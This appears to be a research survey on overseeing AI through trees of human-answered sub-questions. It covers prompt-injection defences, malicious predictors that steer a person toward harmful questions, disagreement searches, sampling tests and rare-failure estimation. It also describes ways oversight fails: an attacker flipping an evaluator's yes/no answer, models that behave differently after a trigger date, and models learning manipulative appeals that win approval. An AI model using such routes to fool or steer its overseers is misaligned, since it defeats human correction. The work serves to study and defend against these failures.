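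Dongol used computer-checked proofs to examine what such defences achieve. His standard is *relative security*, which compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and safeguards but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if every leak of private data could also occur with the reference agent. He proved that a program can protect any fixed plan if, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the program permanently withdraws every action an injection could trigger. Withdrawing them later leaves a gap in the protection. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers only one action and that private data don't affect when the model obeys an injection.

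By this standard, a program that blocks every action is perfectly secure, so someone has to check separately that the agent still does its job. The proofs also assume the planner is correct and don't cover injections that cause harm without leaking data. In Dongol's model of the separation between planner and reader, an injection can corrupt only the reader's answers, but the attacker can choose how.

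The separation protects the evaluator much better than it protects the answer, which is a serious limitation for oversight because the answer is what matters there. If the root question is whether an AI's work is safe to use, and the reader replies yes or no, an attacker only needs to change that one bit. The planner will then follow its plan faithfully and approve unsafe work.

A program can limit the damage from a manipulative text by combining answers about many separate texts, as with the letters about a new tax in section 3. In Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent, the reader scores each customer review from 0 to 10, and a program takes the median. If nine reviews deserve an 8 and a tenth manipulates the reader into giving a 0, the mean falls to 7.2 but the median is still 8. This doesn't help when the answer depends on one document, or when the attacker wrote most of the reviews.

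### Choosing between them

The designs make different demands on the builder:

| | What it refuses | Extra computation | What the builder must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Whole subjects and methods, including harmless questions | Little for a refusal, more if evaluators have to replace a forbidden search with slower work | Which subjects and methods are dangerous |
| Screening | Texts that look dangerous, including false alarms | About double with one inspector per evaluator | How to recognise an unsafe text, and which screener can withstand it |
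| Separating planner and reader | Any answer that doesn't fit the permitted types | 1.88 to 29.6 times as many tokens in Foerster and colleagues' tests | Which answers the planner might need, and which text to distrust |

Screening is the hardest method to rely on against a capable adversary, because someone has to recognise an attack that may be unlike any seen before. Using a program to keep text from the evaluator requires knowing only where the text came from, so it is better suited to text written by the AI under review. Rules make most sense for subjects that aren't needed to answer the root question.

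The rulebook's proposer wanted to combine the rulebook with screening and short messages, and accepted that the resulting system would be too slow to compete with less careful ones. Only a developer already ahead of its rivals could use the system without falling behind, and each extra safeguard would reduce its lead.

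## Finding the sub-question on which predictors disagree

A tree of sub-questions may have a trillion nodes, and people have time to answer very few of them, so a builder has to choose which ones to ask a person. If several models predict the person's answers, an obvious choice is a question on which their predictions differ, because the answer will count against at least one of the models.

Suppose, as in section 3, that one of these predictors is good, the others may be malicious, and nobody knows which is which. A malicious predictor can be a hypothesis inside a single powerful predictor, as well as a separate program that somebody planted. A powerful predictor weighs many hypotheses about where its data come from, and one of them might be that someone with their own aims is simulating the data. That hypothesis could predict well for years and then fail at a moment the simulator had picked.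 One well-chosen question would expose it if the builder found the question in time.

### One answer a day

In an example from Christiano's essay on Arbital, a system answers N = 100,000 questions a day, and a person has time to answer one of them. The day goes well only if all 100,000 predictions are acceptable.

Christiano measures errors by *log loss*, a penalty for giving the true answer a low probability. A predictor loses 1 bit if it gives the true answer a 50% chance and 10 bits if it gives that answer a 1 in 1,024 chance. He assumes that over any series of questions, the predictor loses at most R = 10 bits more than a predictor that is good enough to use.

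On a bad day, the predictor's expected excess loss over all 100,000 questions is at least 1 bit. Asking one question at random reveals, on average, 1/100,000 of that loss. The total loss revealed this way can't exceed 10 bits, so there may be up to 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days, or more than 2,700 years of them.

Better choices could shorten this, but Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely models of the person, and each wrong one makes a single odd prediction that no other model shares. Each answer then eliminates only one wrong model, so it may take about 1,000 days to find the right one. He puts the minimum number of bad days that a strategy can guarantee in general at the smaller of 2ᴿ and N, and would be happy with any guarantee that doesn't grow with N.

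A builder can reduce the number to 1,000 if the predictor keeps an explicit list of hypotheses and at least a thousandth of them are good enough. Each day, the system then asks the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. Many predictors, such as neural networks, have no such list to inspect.

The builder could instead ask the predictor which questions it expects to answer badly, but a bad prediction isn't always informative. If the question is "Pick a number from 1 to 100", even an excellent predictor may lose more than 6 bits, and the reply is almost no evidence about which model is better. The builder needs to know how much worse the predictor is than a good one, but has no good one to compare it with.

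In a tree, N is the number of nodes, which is about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for the 100-bit primes in section 1. Picking nodes at random could therefore allow 2.5 × 10³¹ bad days. Waiting for errors to show up in use doesn't help much either, because an error at a node nobody asks about can still make the root answer wrong. A person can't simply correct the root answer, because they would be adding up numbers the predictor supplied. Christiano thought this version was much harder to solve, and wrote that if it is impossible, his whole approach faces a real challenge.

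### Predictors that disagree on purpose

As noted in section 1, if a system consults the person wherever predictors disagree, a malicious predictor can disagree on purpose to get a harmful question asked. It loses credit when the person's reply proves it wrong, but by then the person has read the question.

The February 2016 scheme from section 3 is meant to prevent this by asking only about questions that arrive in ordinary use. Its author hoped to prove that the number of consultations would grow roughly in proportion to the number of predictors. But a malicious predictor can still wait for a harmful question to arrive, and how much this matters depends on how rare such questions are.

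Suppose one in ten million ordinary questions is unsafe. If 100,000 questions arrive each day, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the year's 36.5 million is unsafe. If the system showed the person one question a day, picked at random, the chance of showing an unsafe one that year would be only 0.004%. But a predictor that can recognise unsafe questions can raise that chance to 97% by disagreeing only when one arrives. If only one question in a trillion is unsafe, the same predictor has just a 0.004% chance of getting an unsafe question shown within a year. The remedy therefore works well only when unsafe questions are extremely rare in ordinary use.

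It also means that the system may have to stop and wait for a person at a bad moment. If many copies are running, they could all stop at once. The scheme's author suggested predicting which questions will come up soon and asking about the contested ones early. Finding those questions requires a search, which the author wanted to keep weak by comparing few candidates and ignoring the predictors' inner workings. A malicious predictor would have at most 10 bits of influence over the question if the search chose among 1,000 candidates, compared with about 1,300 bits if it chose among all strings of 280 letters and spaces.

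A weak search will rarely find difficult questions, which builders want to invent in advance so that they can discover bad predictions before those do damage. If builders required invented questions to look like ordinary ones, they would miss failures that occur only in unusual cases.

Another approach is to make agents risk points when they disagree. In *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, Christiano imagines ten agents, of which perhaps one or two are helpful. Each starts with a limited number of points. An agent can propose an action and claim that the person would approve of it. Any other agent can challenge the claim, and the loser of the argument gives points to the winner. The person focuses on claims where the agents disagree strongly.

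Malicious agents that start pointless arguments would eventually run out of points. But an agent might be willing to use all its points on one argument that corrupts the person judging it. The arguments could also be very frequent and very complicated, and the agents making them could be much cleverer than the judge. Christiano called the proposal very rough and guessed that it would work only if the arguments worked.

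### Following a disagreement down the tree

If the predictors already disagree at the root, a much faster way to find a disputed node is to use the paired sub-questions from section 3. A person who receives a question X either answers it or writes two sub-questions, Y and Z. The reply to Z, with the answer to Y attached, becomes the answer to X.

The predictors have to predict both what the person would do with a question and what the whole tree would answer. When two of them disagree about the answer to X, the search goes as follows:

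1. Compare what they expect the person to do with X. If they disagree, ask the person about X.
2. If they expect the same Y and Z, compare their answers to Y. If these differ, repeat the search from Y.
3. If they agree on Y, repeat the search from Z with the agreed answer attached.

Take the primes below 64 again, with one predictor that makes the mistake about 57:

| Question | Predictor A | Predictor B | What the search does |
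|---|---|---|---|
| How many primes are there from 0 to 63? | 18 | 19 | Finds that both expect the person to ask about 0 to 31 |
| How many are there from 0 to 31? | 11 | 11 | Attaches the 11 to the other sub-question |
| Given 11 from 0 to 31, how many are there from 0 to 63? | 18 | 19 | Finds that both expect the person to ask about 32 to 63 |
| How many are there from 32 to 63? | 7 | 8 | Continues from here |
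| Is 57 prime? (several steps later) | No | Yes | Asks the person |

The search moves down ten times before it reaches 57. The person's reply then shows which predictor is better at predicting that person, which isn't the same as being right about primes. If the person mistakes 57 for a prime, as many people do, predictor B counts as the better predictor.

A binary tree 40 levels deep has more than 10¹² nodes, but the search needs only about 120 comparisons. It makes three at each level: the answer to X, what the person does with X, and the answer to Y. Below the root, it can skip comparing the answers to X, since the level above has already shown that they differ. That leaves about 80 comparisons. A program makes all of them, and the person reads only one question.

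This search works only if the predictors disagree on the root question. Suppose predictor B counts 57 as a prime but misses 59. Its total is still the correct 18, so the search never starts, but B will give the wrong count if someone asks how many primes are below 58. If all the predictors make the same mistake, no search for disagreement will find it.

A predictor might also contradict itself. If B reports 19 at the root but agrees with A about what the person would ask and about every sub-answer, the search finds no disputed sub-question. In that case, a program can detect that B's answers are inconsistent and lower B's score without asking anyone.

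Disagreements are harder to locate when predictors give probabilities. If two predictors differ by 50 percentage points at the root, the whole gap could come from tiny differences at a trillion nodes. No single node would then show a disagreement that one answer could settle.

The most serious condition is that every node the search might visit has to be safe. A malicious predictor can steer the search to any node by choosing where to disagree at each branch. In a tree with 40 levels, this gives the predictor about 40 bits of influence over which question the search reaches, even though the search needs only 120 comparisons. A search through 1,000 candidates gives it about 10 bits.

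The search's proposer assumed that no question in the tree, or in a sample of it, is unsafe to ask. Checking a sample offers little protection, because if one node in a trillion is unsafe, random sampling will almost certainly miss it, while a malicious predictor could lead the person directly to it. Section 3 considered whether anyone should use a tree with an unsafe node. That question is more urgent for this search because a malicious predictor needs only one such node.

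### How computers settle the same kind of dispute

Computer scientists use a very similar search to check work by servers they don't trust. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum describe how a client with a weak computer can give the same job to several servers and be sure of finding the correct answer if at least one server is honest.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. If two servers run the same program on the same input and report different outputs, there must be a step that they start in the same state and end in different states. A referee can find it by asking both servers for their state halfway through. If they agree there, the dispute lies in the second half; otherwise it lies in the first. For a program with a trillion steps, repeating this about 40 times isolates a single step, which the referee runs to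 see which server is wrong. The servers send a short fingerprint of each state, which stops them from claiming a different state later. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype for Windows programs and found it practical on real cloud servers.

Arun and colleagues extended the method to training neural networks. Their referee finds the training step where two companies' results diverge, then finds the first operation in that step where they differ, such as a matrix multiplication, and repeats only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Honest companies have to get identical results down to the last bit, so the researchers wrote software that makes different chips add numbers in the same order. If every company is dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong result.

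Dishonest parties can also lie during the search. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) lets the referee check each party's claims as the search proceeds. The number of matches an honest party needs then grows only logarithmically with the number of parties, so an honest party facing a million opponents needs about twenty matches.

People are much worse referees for this purpose than computers, which can run any disputed instruction without being harmed and get the same result every time. A person may answer the same question differently on different days, and the dispute may have been meant to harm that person.

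*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) comes closer to the problem of mixed predictors. A learner has to choose the better of two models when checking the truth is expensive, as when it takes a laboratory experiment. The learner leaves most of the work to two competing helpers, at least one of which is honest. It obtains a random sample of the inputs on which the models differ, using a procedure that a dishonest helper can't bias. Each helper then reports what it claims are the correct answers for those inputs, and if the helpers contradict each other, the learner checks one of the disputed answers itself.

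That single check is enough to choose, with high probability, a model whose error rate is at most slightly higher than the better model's. Getting within 10% takes roughly a hundred sampled inputs, ignoring a constant factor. But in the worst case, the helpers have to examine exponentially many inputs to find where the models differ.

Randomly sampling a hundred of the questions on which the predictors disagree limits a malicious predictor's choice of question to those hundred. But the predictors' own answers determine where they disagree, so if the malicious predictor disagrees with the good one only on harmful questions, every question in the sample will be harmful.

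### How many questions a person must answer

The searches above find one disputed question. A mixture may contain a great many malicious hypotheses, and each can cause a new dispute, so the builder also needs to know how many answers it takes to remove them all.

When single mistakes are harmless, a predictor can learn quickly by weighing its hypotheses. The number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the true hypothesis's initial weight. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, that is about 10 mistakes. Even a small number of mistakes is too many if a single one can be catastrophic.

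Suppose there are N hypotheses about a person, only one of which is right, and the system faces N dangerous decisions. On all but one of these decisions, a single wrong hypothesis disagrees with the others, which support the right action. On the remaining decision, all the wrong hypotheses support a catastrophic action and only the right one disagrees. Because one hypothesis disagrees with all the rest every time, the system can't tell which kind of decision it faces and has to ask the person about each one. With 1,024 hypotheses, this takes 1,024 questions instead of 10, the same gap as between 2ᴿ and R in Christiano's problem.

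Overhead proportional to 1/w is impractically large for complicated hypotheses. A common way to set the starting weights is to halve a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its description. A model of a person that takes a trillion bits to describe would then start with a weight of 2 to the power of minus one trillion.

One proposed algorithm does better by assuming that malicious hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε in the mixture and that the right hypothesis has a weight of at least δ. The algorithm discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. For each yes-or-no question, it adds up the weight of the remaining hypotheses on each side. If one side leads by more than ε or has all the remaining weight, the algorithm gives that side's answer. Otherwise it asks the person and discards every hypothesis that was wrong.

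A lead of more than ε is enough because the malicious hypotheses can't account for all of it. The other hypotheses would still favour the same answer without them.

Early on, the system asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each reply removes about half of the remaining weight. About log₂(1/ε) replies bring the total down to around ε. After that, each reply removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, which can happen at most about ε/δ times. If malicious hypotheses have 1% of the weight (ε = 0.01) and the right one has 0.01% (δ = 0.0001), the numbers are:

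| Method | Approximate number of questions | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whenever any hypothesis dissents, in the worst case | 1/δ | 10,000 |
| Ask only when neither side leads by more than ε | log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ | 107 |
| The same, if a person's answers vary | (ε/δ)² | 10,000 |

The last row shows what a critic of the algorithm expected, not a proved result. If the critic is right, ordinary human inconsistency would cancel the whole gain in this example.

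The number of questions then depends mainly on ε/δ, the weight of the malicious hypotheses relative to the right one. The same critic thought there was a significant chance that this ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean at least 10³⁰ questions. The ratio could be that large if the shortest description of a good model were 100 bits longer than that of an effective malicious one. For models a trillion bits long, 100 bits is one part in ten billion, so it would be surprising if the two lengths always differed by less.

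A defender of this kind of method replied that malicious models should be the longer ones. A malicious model has to predict what the person would say and also decide when to depart from it, so the part that makes the prediction should be shorter than the whole model. But a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program can write a very long one and then run it. Similarly, a short description of a clever reasoner might produce a detailed model of a person that would take far more space to write out directly.

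The defender and the critic also disagreed about how quickly malicious models would be eliminated. If many of them make their false predictions at the same moment, a single answer eliminates them all. The defender expected this to be common, because some moments are much better for causing harm than others and no model gains by holding back to help the rest. The critic answered that the system is almost certain to ask the person at a moment when many models make false predictions, so capable models would choose moments when few others do. I think the critic's argument is stronger if the models are as capable as the problem assumes, but nobody has a way to measure ε/δ for a real predictor.

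Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a result for people whose answers vary. Their system learns by imitating a person and considers only the highest-weighted models of that person. It gives each possible answer the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks the person, so it asks more often when the models disagree more. If one model gives "yes" a 90% chance and another gives it 80%, the system says "yes" 80% of the time, says "no" 10% of the time and asks the person 10% of the time.

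Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t. The theorem says that the expected value of the sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most

|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible answers, w is the starting weight of the true model, and α sets how much weight a model needs before the system takes it seriously. The system may never stop asking, but it must ask less and less often. Because α has to be smaller than w, the limit grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w, so halving w makes it about sixteen times as large.

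In practice the system can do far better than this. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to fussy clients, with about half a million possible models of the agent's taste. The system asked the agent about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit in this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be useful for such a short run.

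Cohen and colleagues also show that if something would be very unlikely when the person makes every decision, it remains unlikely when the system acts in the person's place. In a tree of 10¹² nodes, keeping the total added risk small may require an added risk below one in a trillion at each node, and the number of questions probably grows at least as fast as that risk shrinks. The proof also requires the true model of the person to be among the system's hypotheses, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic.

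### Learning from a mentor

An agent can instead ask whenever a situation looks unfamiliar, without keeping a list of weighted hypotheses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can either act or ask a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to keep the product of these chances as high as the mentor would.

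The agent needs some link between similar situations to learn anything about those it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that if the agent does what the mentor would do in a similar situation, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

Their first theorem shows that, despite this assumption, any agent that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. For example, suppose every situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range has 10,000 equal sections, each with its own right action. Let L = 1, so that a wrong action adds a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps learns the right action for at most 1,000 sections. In the rest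 it has to guess, and it will be wrong about half the time. It will take around 450,000 wrong actions, and their small risks add up to leave it about a 0.001% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour has enough structure, for example if the set of possible policies has a limited *VC dimension* and situations don't bunch up too much. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations that the policies can treat in every combination of ways. The agent mostly follows the policies that have matched the mentor so far, but it asks the mentor when the situation is too far from any earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. As the number of steps grows, both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks fall towards zero.

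*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also have to achieve a goal, in a world where their actions have permanent effects. Without help, an agent could face two doors that look the same, one leading to lasting success and the other to lasting failure, and have no way to choose. The new proof allows infinitely many situations, whereas earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number, so the agent could eventually ask about each one.

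How often the agent has to ask depends on the number of dimensions, n, needed to describe a situation. The guaranteed share of steps falls as T to the power of −1/(4n + 2) in the 2024 paper and −1/(2n + 2) in the 2025 one. For a trillion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question (2024) | Share of steps with a question (2025) |
|---|---|---|
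| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 52% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

These are upper limits, and a real agent may need to ask much less. But describing a question written in ordinary language could easily take hundreds of dimensions. With that many, the agent could ask about nearly everything for longer than any tree would run and still be within the theorem's limits.

### When asking does harm

All these guarantees assume that asking is safe. The algorithm with ε and δ relies on the stated assumption that replacing a safe answer with a question to the user can't make things unsafe, and its author added that people should question this. It is the assumption most likely to fail for a tree of sub-questions.

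The proofs use it in slightly different ways. In Plaut and colleagues' proof, the mentor follows a fixed policy, so the agent's questions can't change how the mentor answers later. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee about unlikely events requires the person to behave the same way no matter who made the earlier decisions. Reading a manipulative question may change how the person behaves, and then the proof no longer applies.

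Asking people about unfamiliar situations can make matters worse. As section 3 explained, people's good sense may depend on features of the questions they are used to, so a rule that sends them the strangest questions may select the ones they handle worst. A surgeon supervising a robot usually handles an unusual case more safely than the robot would, but reading an unusual text can itself be dangerous.

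Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, show how much these methods can rely on the mentor. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a large negative reward is possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from an untested plan. It hands control to a mentor if its prospects look bad enough, and also at random with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, or at most about 15,000 times in the first million steps. In the long run it does nearly as well as its best mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that, for dangers simple enough to describe briefly, the agent won't trigger one unless a mentor has already done so. This guarantee is reassuring if the mentors are safe, but much less so if the danger is a question that turns a mentor against the task.

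The system could decline to act instead of asking. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent without a mentor that stays cautious when a situation looks unfamiliar and learns only if a mistake wouldn't be catastrophic. The agent can do well when most situations are fairly close to what it knows. If every situation is far from its experience, it can't explore safely, so it can't learn which unfamiliar actions are worthwhile.

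A mixture of predictors can also choose an answer without consulting anyone. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a system with several models, some of which are safe. The system picks a model at random, draws an answer from it and checks how likely every model was to give that answer. The answer is likely to pass if the models that assign it the lowest probabilities assign it nearly as much as the others do. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the system gives no answer.

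The chance of a harmful answer is then at most the number of attempts multiplied by the average risk of the safest models. Suppose three of five models are safe and each gives a harmful answer one time in a million. With ten attempts, the risk is at most 1 in 100,000, even if the other two models are malicious. How often the system gives no answer depends on how much the models overlap. Over ten attempts, it gives no answer about 3% of the time if each attempt has a 30% chance of passing, and about 90% of the time if that chance is 1%. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), which proposes excluding models that seem unsafe, criticises the method for often giving no answer and found it much less secure when an adversary controls the unsafe models.

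Consensus sampling is poorly suited to this section's opening problem, in which only one predictor is known to be good. The limit on risk still holds with a single safe model, but Kalai and colleagues point out that an adversary can then force the system to abstain every time.

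## What a random sample of sub-questions can guarantee

Section 6's limits on how often a learner has to ask for help all depend on the assumption that asking is safe. A builder can test that assumption by checking a random sample of the tree's nodes. If n independently chosen nodes are all safe, the builder can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of the tree's nodes are unsafe.

If a share p of the nodes is unsafe, the chance that n random nodes are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is 3. So if 300 random nodes are all safe, we can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the tree's nodes are unsafe. If 100 million (10⁸) random nodes are all safe, that limit falls to 3 in 100 million, but a tree of 10¹² nodes could still contain 30,000 unsafe ones.

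If the builder wants the expected number of unsafe nodes in a tree of N nodes to be at most 0.01, the unsafe share has to be below 0.01/N. Showing this takes about 300N clean samples, or 300 times the number of nodes in the tree. Such a test makes sense only if the builder plans to run many trees of the same kind and can draw samples from all of them. For a single tree, checking nearly every node takes less work. If exactly one node is unsafe, a builder who wants a 95% chance of finding it has to check 95% of the nodes.

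Choosing nodes evenly is also hard, because nobody can list all the nodes of a very large tree. The obvious method, starting at the root and following a random branch at each split until reaching a leaf, samples unevenly. If one branch at the root ends immediately and the other leads to a million leaves, half the samples will land on the same leaf. The builder can give that leaf less weight in the calculation, but the larger branch will still get only half the checks.

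### When one bad node is enough

The unsafe share the builder can tolerate depends on how much harm one node can do. When a program counts letters for and against a new tax, as in section 3, each manipulative letter changes the count by only one. If the builder checks a random 300 of 10,000 letters and finds them all harmless, the builder can be 95% confident that manipulation affects fewer than 100 answers, which may be enough.

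The requirement is much stricter if evaluators read each other's answers, because one corrupted evaluator can then make the root answer wrong. If each node is unsafe independently with probability p, the chance that a tree of N nodes contains no unsafe node is about e^(−pN). This is 37% when p is 1/N and 99% when p is 0.01/N. So p has to be well below 1/N, and it has to shrink in proportion as the tree grows.

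Redundancy can relax this requirement when failures are random. Christiano uses *reliability amplification* to mean combining several agents that rarely fail into a group that fails even more rarely. He imagines feeling an irresistible urge to see the world destroyed on one day in a million, and wants a group of copies that would act on it on only one day in a billion. The standard method is the majority vote from section 2. If three copies each fail independently with probability ε, the majority fails with probability about 3ε². Two good answers may be worded differently, so in Christiano's version the copies vote on whether to approve an answer.

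As section 2 explained, repetition doesn't help against an attack, which affects every copy in the same way. Suppose a tree has 10¹² nodes, an evaluator has a random lapse one time in a million, and one question in 100 million is an attack:

| Copies at each node | Expected nodes lost to lapses | Expected nodes lost to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 10,000 |

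Using five copies nearly eliminates lapses for five times the work, but the attacks remain. Christiano's formal statement of the problem excludes attacks by assuming an agent that is very likely to behave well on every input, which rules out an agent that is certain to fail on even a few rare inputs. The share of attacks therefore still has to be well below 1/N, and a sample has to show that it is that low.

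### What ten testers could cover

Christiano estimated how large a test people could run. Someone who generates a random question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 questions a year, so ten people produce 2 million. He suspected that with a little selection, the testers would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by choosing at random. If they find none in a year, the result depends heavily on that factor:

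| How much more often selection finds attacks | Equivalent number of random questions | Unsafe nodes a tree of 10¹² could still contain |
|---|---|---|
| No more often | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| 10 times | 20 million | 150,000 |
| 1,000 times | 2 billion | 1,500 |

Christiano concluded that it would be easy to test whether 100 million random questions contain an attack. He would be surprised if testers found one that worked on a careful evaluator, and he thought they could probably strengthen the evaluator against any they did find. His guess in section 4 that 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe rests on this reasoning. Even at the best rate in the table, ten testers would take 5 × 10²⁰ years to cover 10³⁰ questions, the number he distrusted.

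The weakest part of the estimate is the benefit of selection, because nobody can measure it until the testers have found some attacks. If the testers concentrate on ideological arguments and the danger is a magic phrase, they may do no better than the top row, and could do worse because they would spend less time on random strings.

The questions are also random only in section 4's sense, meaning that Christiano might come up with them himself. A clean result would provide little evidence about questions from a source that works differently.

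### The questions a system actually sends

A sample is evidence only about the distribution it came from, so a sample from the natural distribution may not represent the induced one (section 2). UK AISI warns that a trained system might concentrate its questions in the small part of the natural distribution where people fail.

For example, suppose people lose their judgement when a question contains a certain emotional appeal, and one ordinary question in a billion contains it. A test of 100 million ordinary questions has about a 90% chance of missing the appeal. If a tree contains 20 ordinary questions, the chance that any of them contains the appeal is 1 in 50 million.

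Now suppose a model writes the sub-questions, and its training rewards it when evaluators approve of its work. It may learn that the appeal wins approval and start putting it in half its questions. A tree of 20 questions would then have a 99.9999% chance of containing the appeal at least once. The test was right about ordinary questions, but its result doesn't apply to the questions the model now writes.

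The builder can put an upper limit on the danger if they know how far apart the two distributions are. If the system asks no question more than M times as often as people ordinarily meet it, the unsafe share of the system's questions is at most M times the unsafe share of ordinary questions. A clean test of 10⁸ ordinary questions limits their unsafe share to 3 × 10⁻⁸. Once M reaches about 33 million, the limit is useless because it allows every question the system asks to be unsafe. That value of M corresponds to 25 bits of selection, and the malicious predictor in section 6 had about 40 bits of influence over where the search went.

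Sampling the questions the system actually sends is safer. UK AISI points out that researchers can always observe these by running the trained system, whereas they may not know the natural distribution. But the result applies only to that version of the system. If the builder finds an unsafe question and trains the model to stop asking it, the model's other questions may change too, so the builder has to draw a new sample.

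A system may also change its behaviour without further training. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No sample taken before then, however large, would reveal the problem unless the testers made the model wrongly detect that it was 2032.

Rewording a question can have a large effect on a language-model evaluator even when the rewording isn't meant to trick it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model produce 25 such rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request, which asked for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand with the riskiest rewording. The lower figure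 is too small to confirm by ordinary sampling, but the researchers found shifts of several orders of magnitude across many requests.

### Unsafe nodes that pass the test

The 3/n limit assumes that checkers can tell whether a node is safe. If they recognise only one unsafe node in ten, the limit rises to 30/n, and if they recognise none, a clean sample is no evidence of safety. The most dangerous questions may be the hardest to count, because a reader who is turned against the task by such a question has no reason to report it.

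Even honest errors are hard to count. A reader of UK AISI's essay asked how to measure how often people are wrong about questions with no known correct answers. One reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. That works for errors that extra effort corrects, but an attack might corrupt the larger team too.

Sampling also exposes people to the unsafe questions it is meant to find. Ruling out an unsafe share of one in a million takes about 3 million samples, and if that is the true share, the checkers will read about three unsafe questions on average. The builder can reduce the harm by using checkers who have no influence over the tree and by keeping their answers out of the training data. Christiano suggested mixing the tests freely with the collection of training data, which would make the tests more realistic but would let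 the checkers' answers into the training data.

A builder can test a model instead of exposing people. Restarting the model erases whatever it has read, so the builder can ask it the same question thousands of times. The results apply only to that model, so they are most useful for trees in which models are the evaluators.

### Forecasting from near misses

A simple count treats all safe answers alike, although some questions come much closer than others to making a model fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to predict failures in sets of questions much larger than they test. For each question, they estimate an *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model responds with a specific harmful behaviour.

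They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. Among these ten, the score should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of how rare questions with that score are. They fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to rarer questions.

To see what this means, suppose the riskiest question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. A straight line implies that it will shrink by another quarter each time the number of questions grows tenfold:

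| Number of questions | Chance of failure on the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 340 |

Counting failures in a single pass through the 1,000 test questions would almost certainly have given zero, with no sign of this trend.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their tests of this kind, 34% of the forecasts were too low, the more dangerous error. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

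The forecasts assume that the test questions and the later ones come from the same distribution, so they don't solve the problem of induced questions. The researchers also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and going from a test of 10⁸ questions to a tree of 10¹² nodes takes four. The method also needs near misses, because there would be nothing to extrapolate from if one phrase broke the model completely and every similar phrase had no effect.

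### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study how to estimate the probability of outputs too rare for random sampling to detect. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an ordinary sample will almost certainly give an estimate of zero in such cases. Rare behaviour can still matter when a model is widely used. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, point out that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so something that happens once in a million replies would happen thousands of times a day.

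One solution is to make failures more common on purpose, then correct the estimate for this. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, then sample replies from that version. They weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives the same reply once in 10. Among 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as a thousandth of a harmful reply, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful reply.

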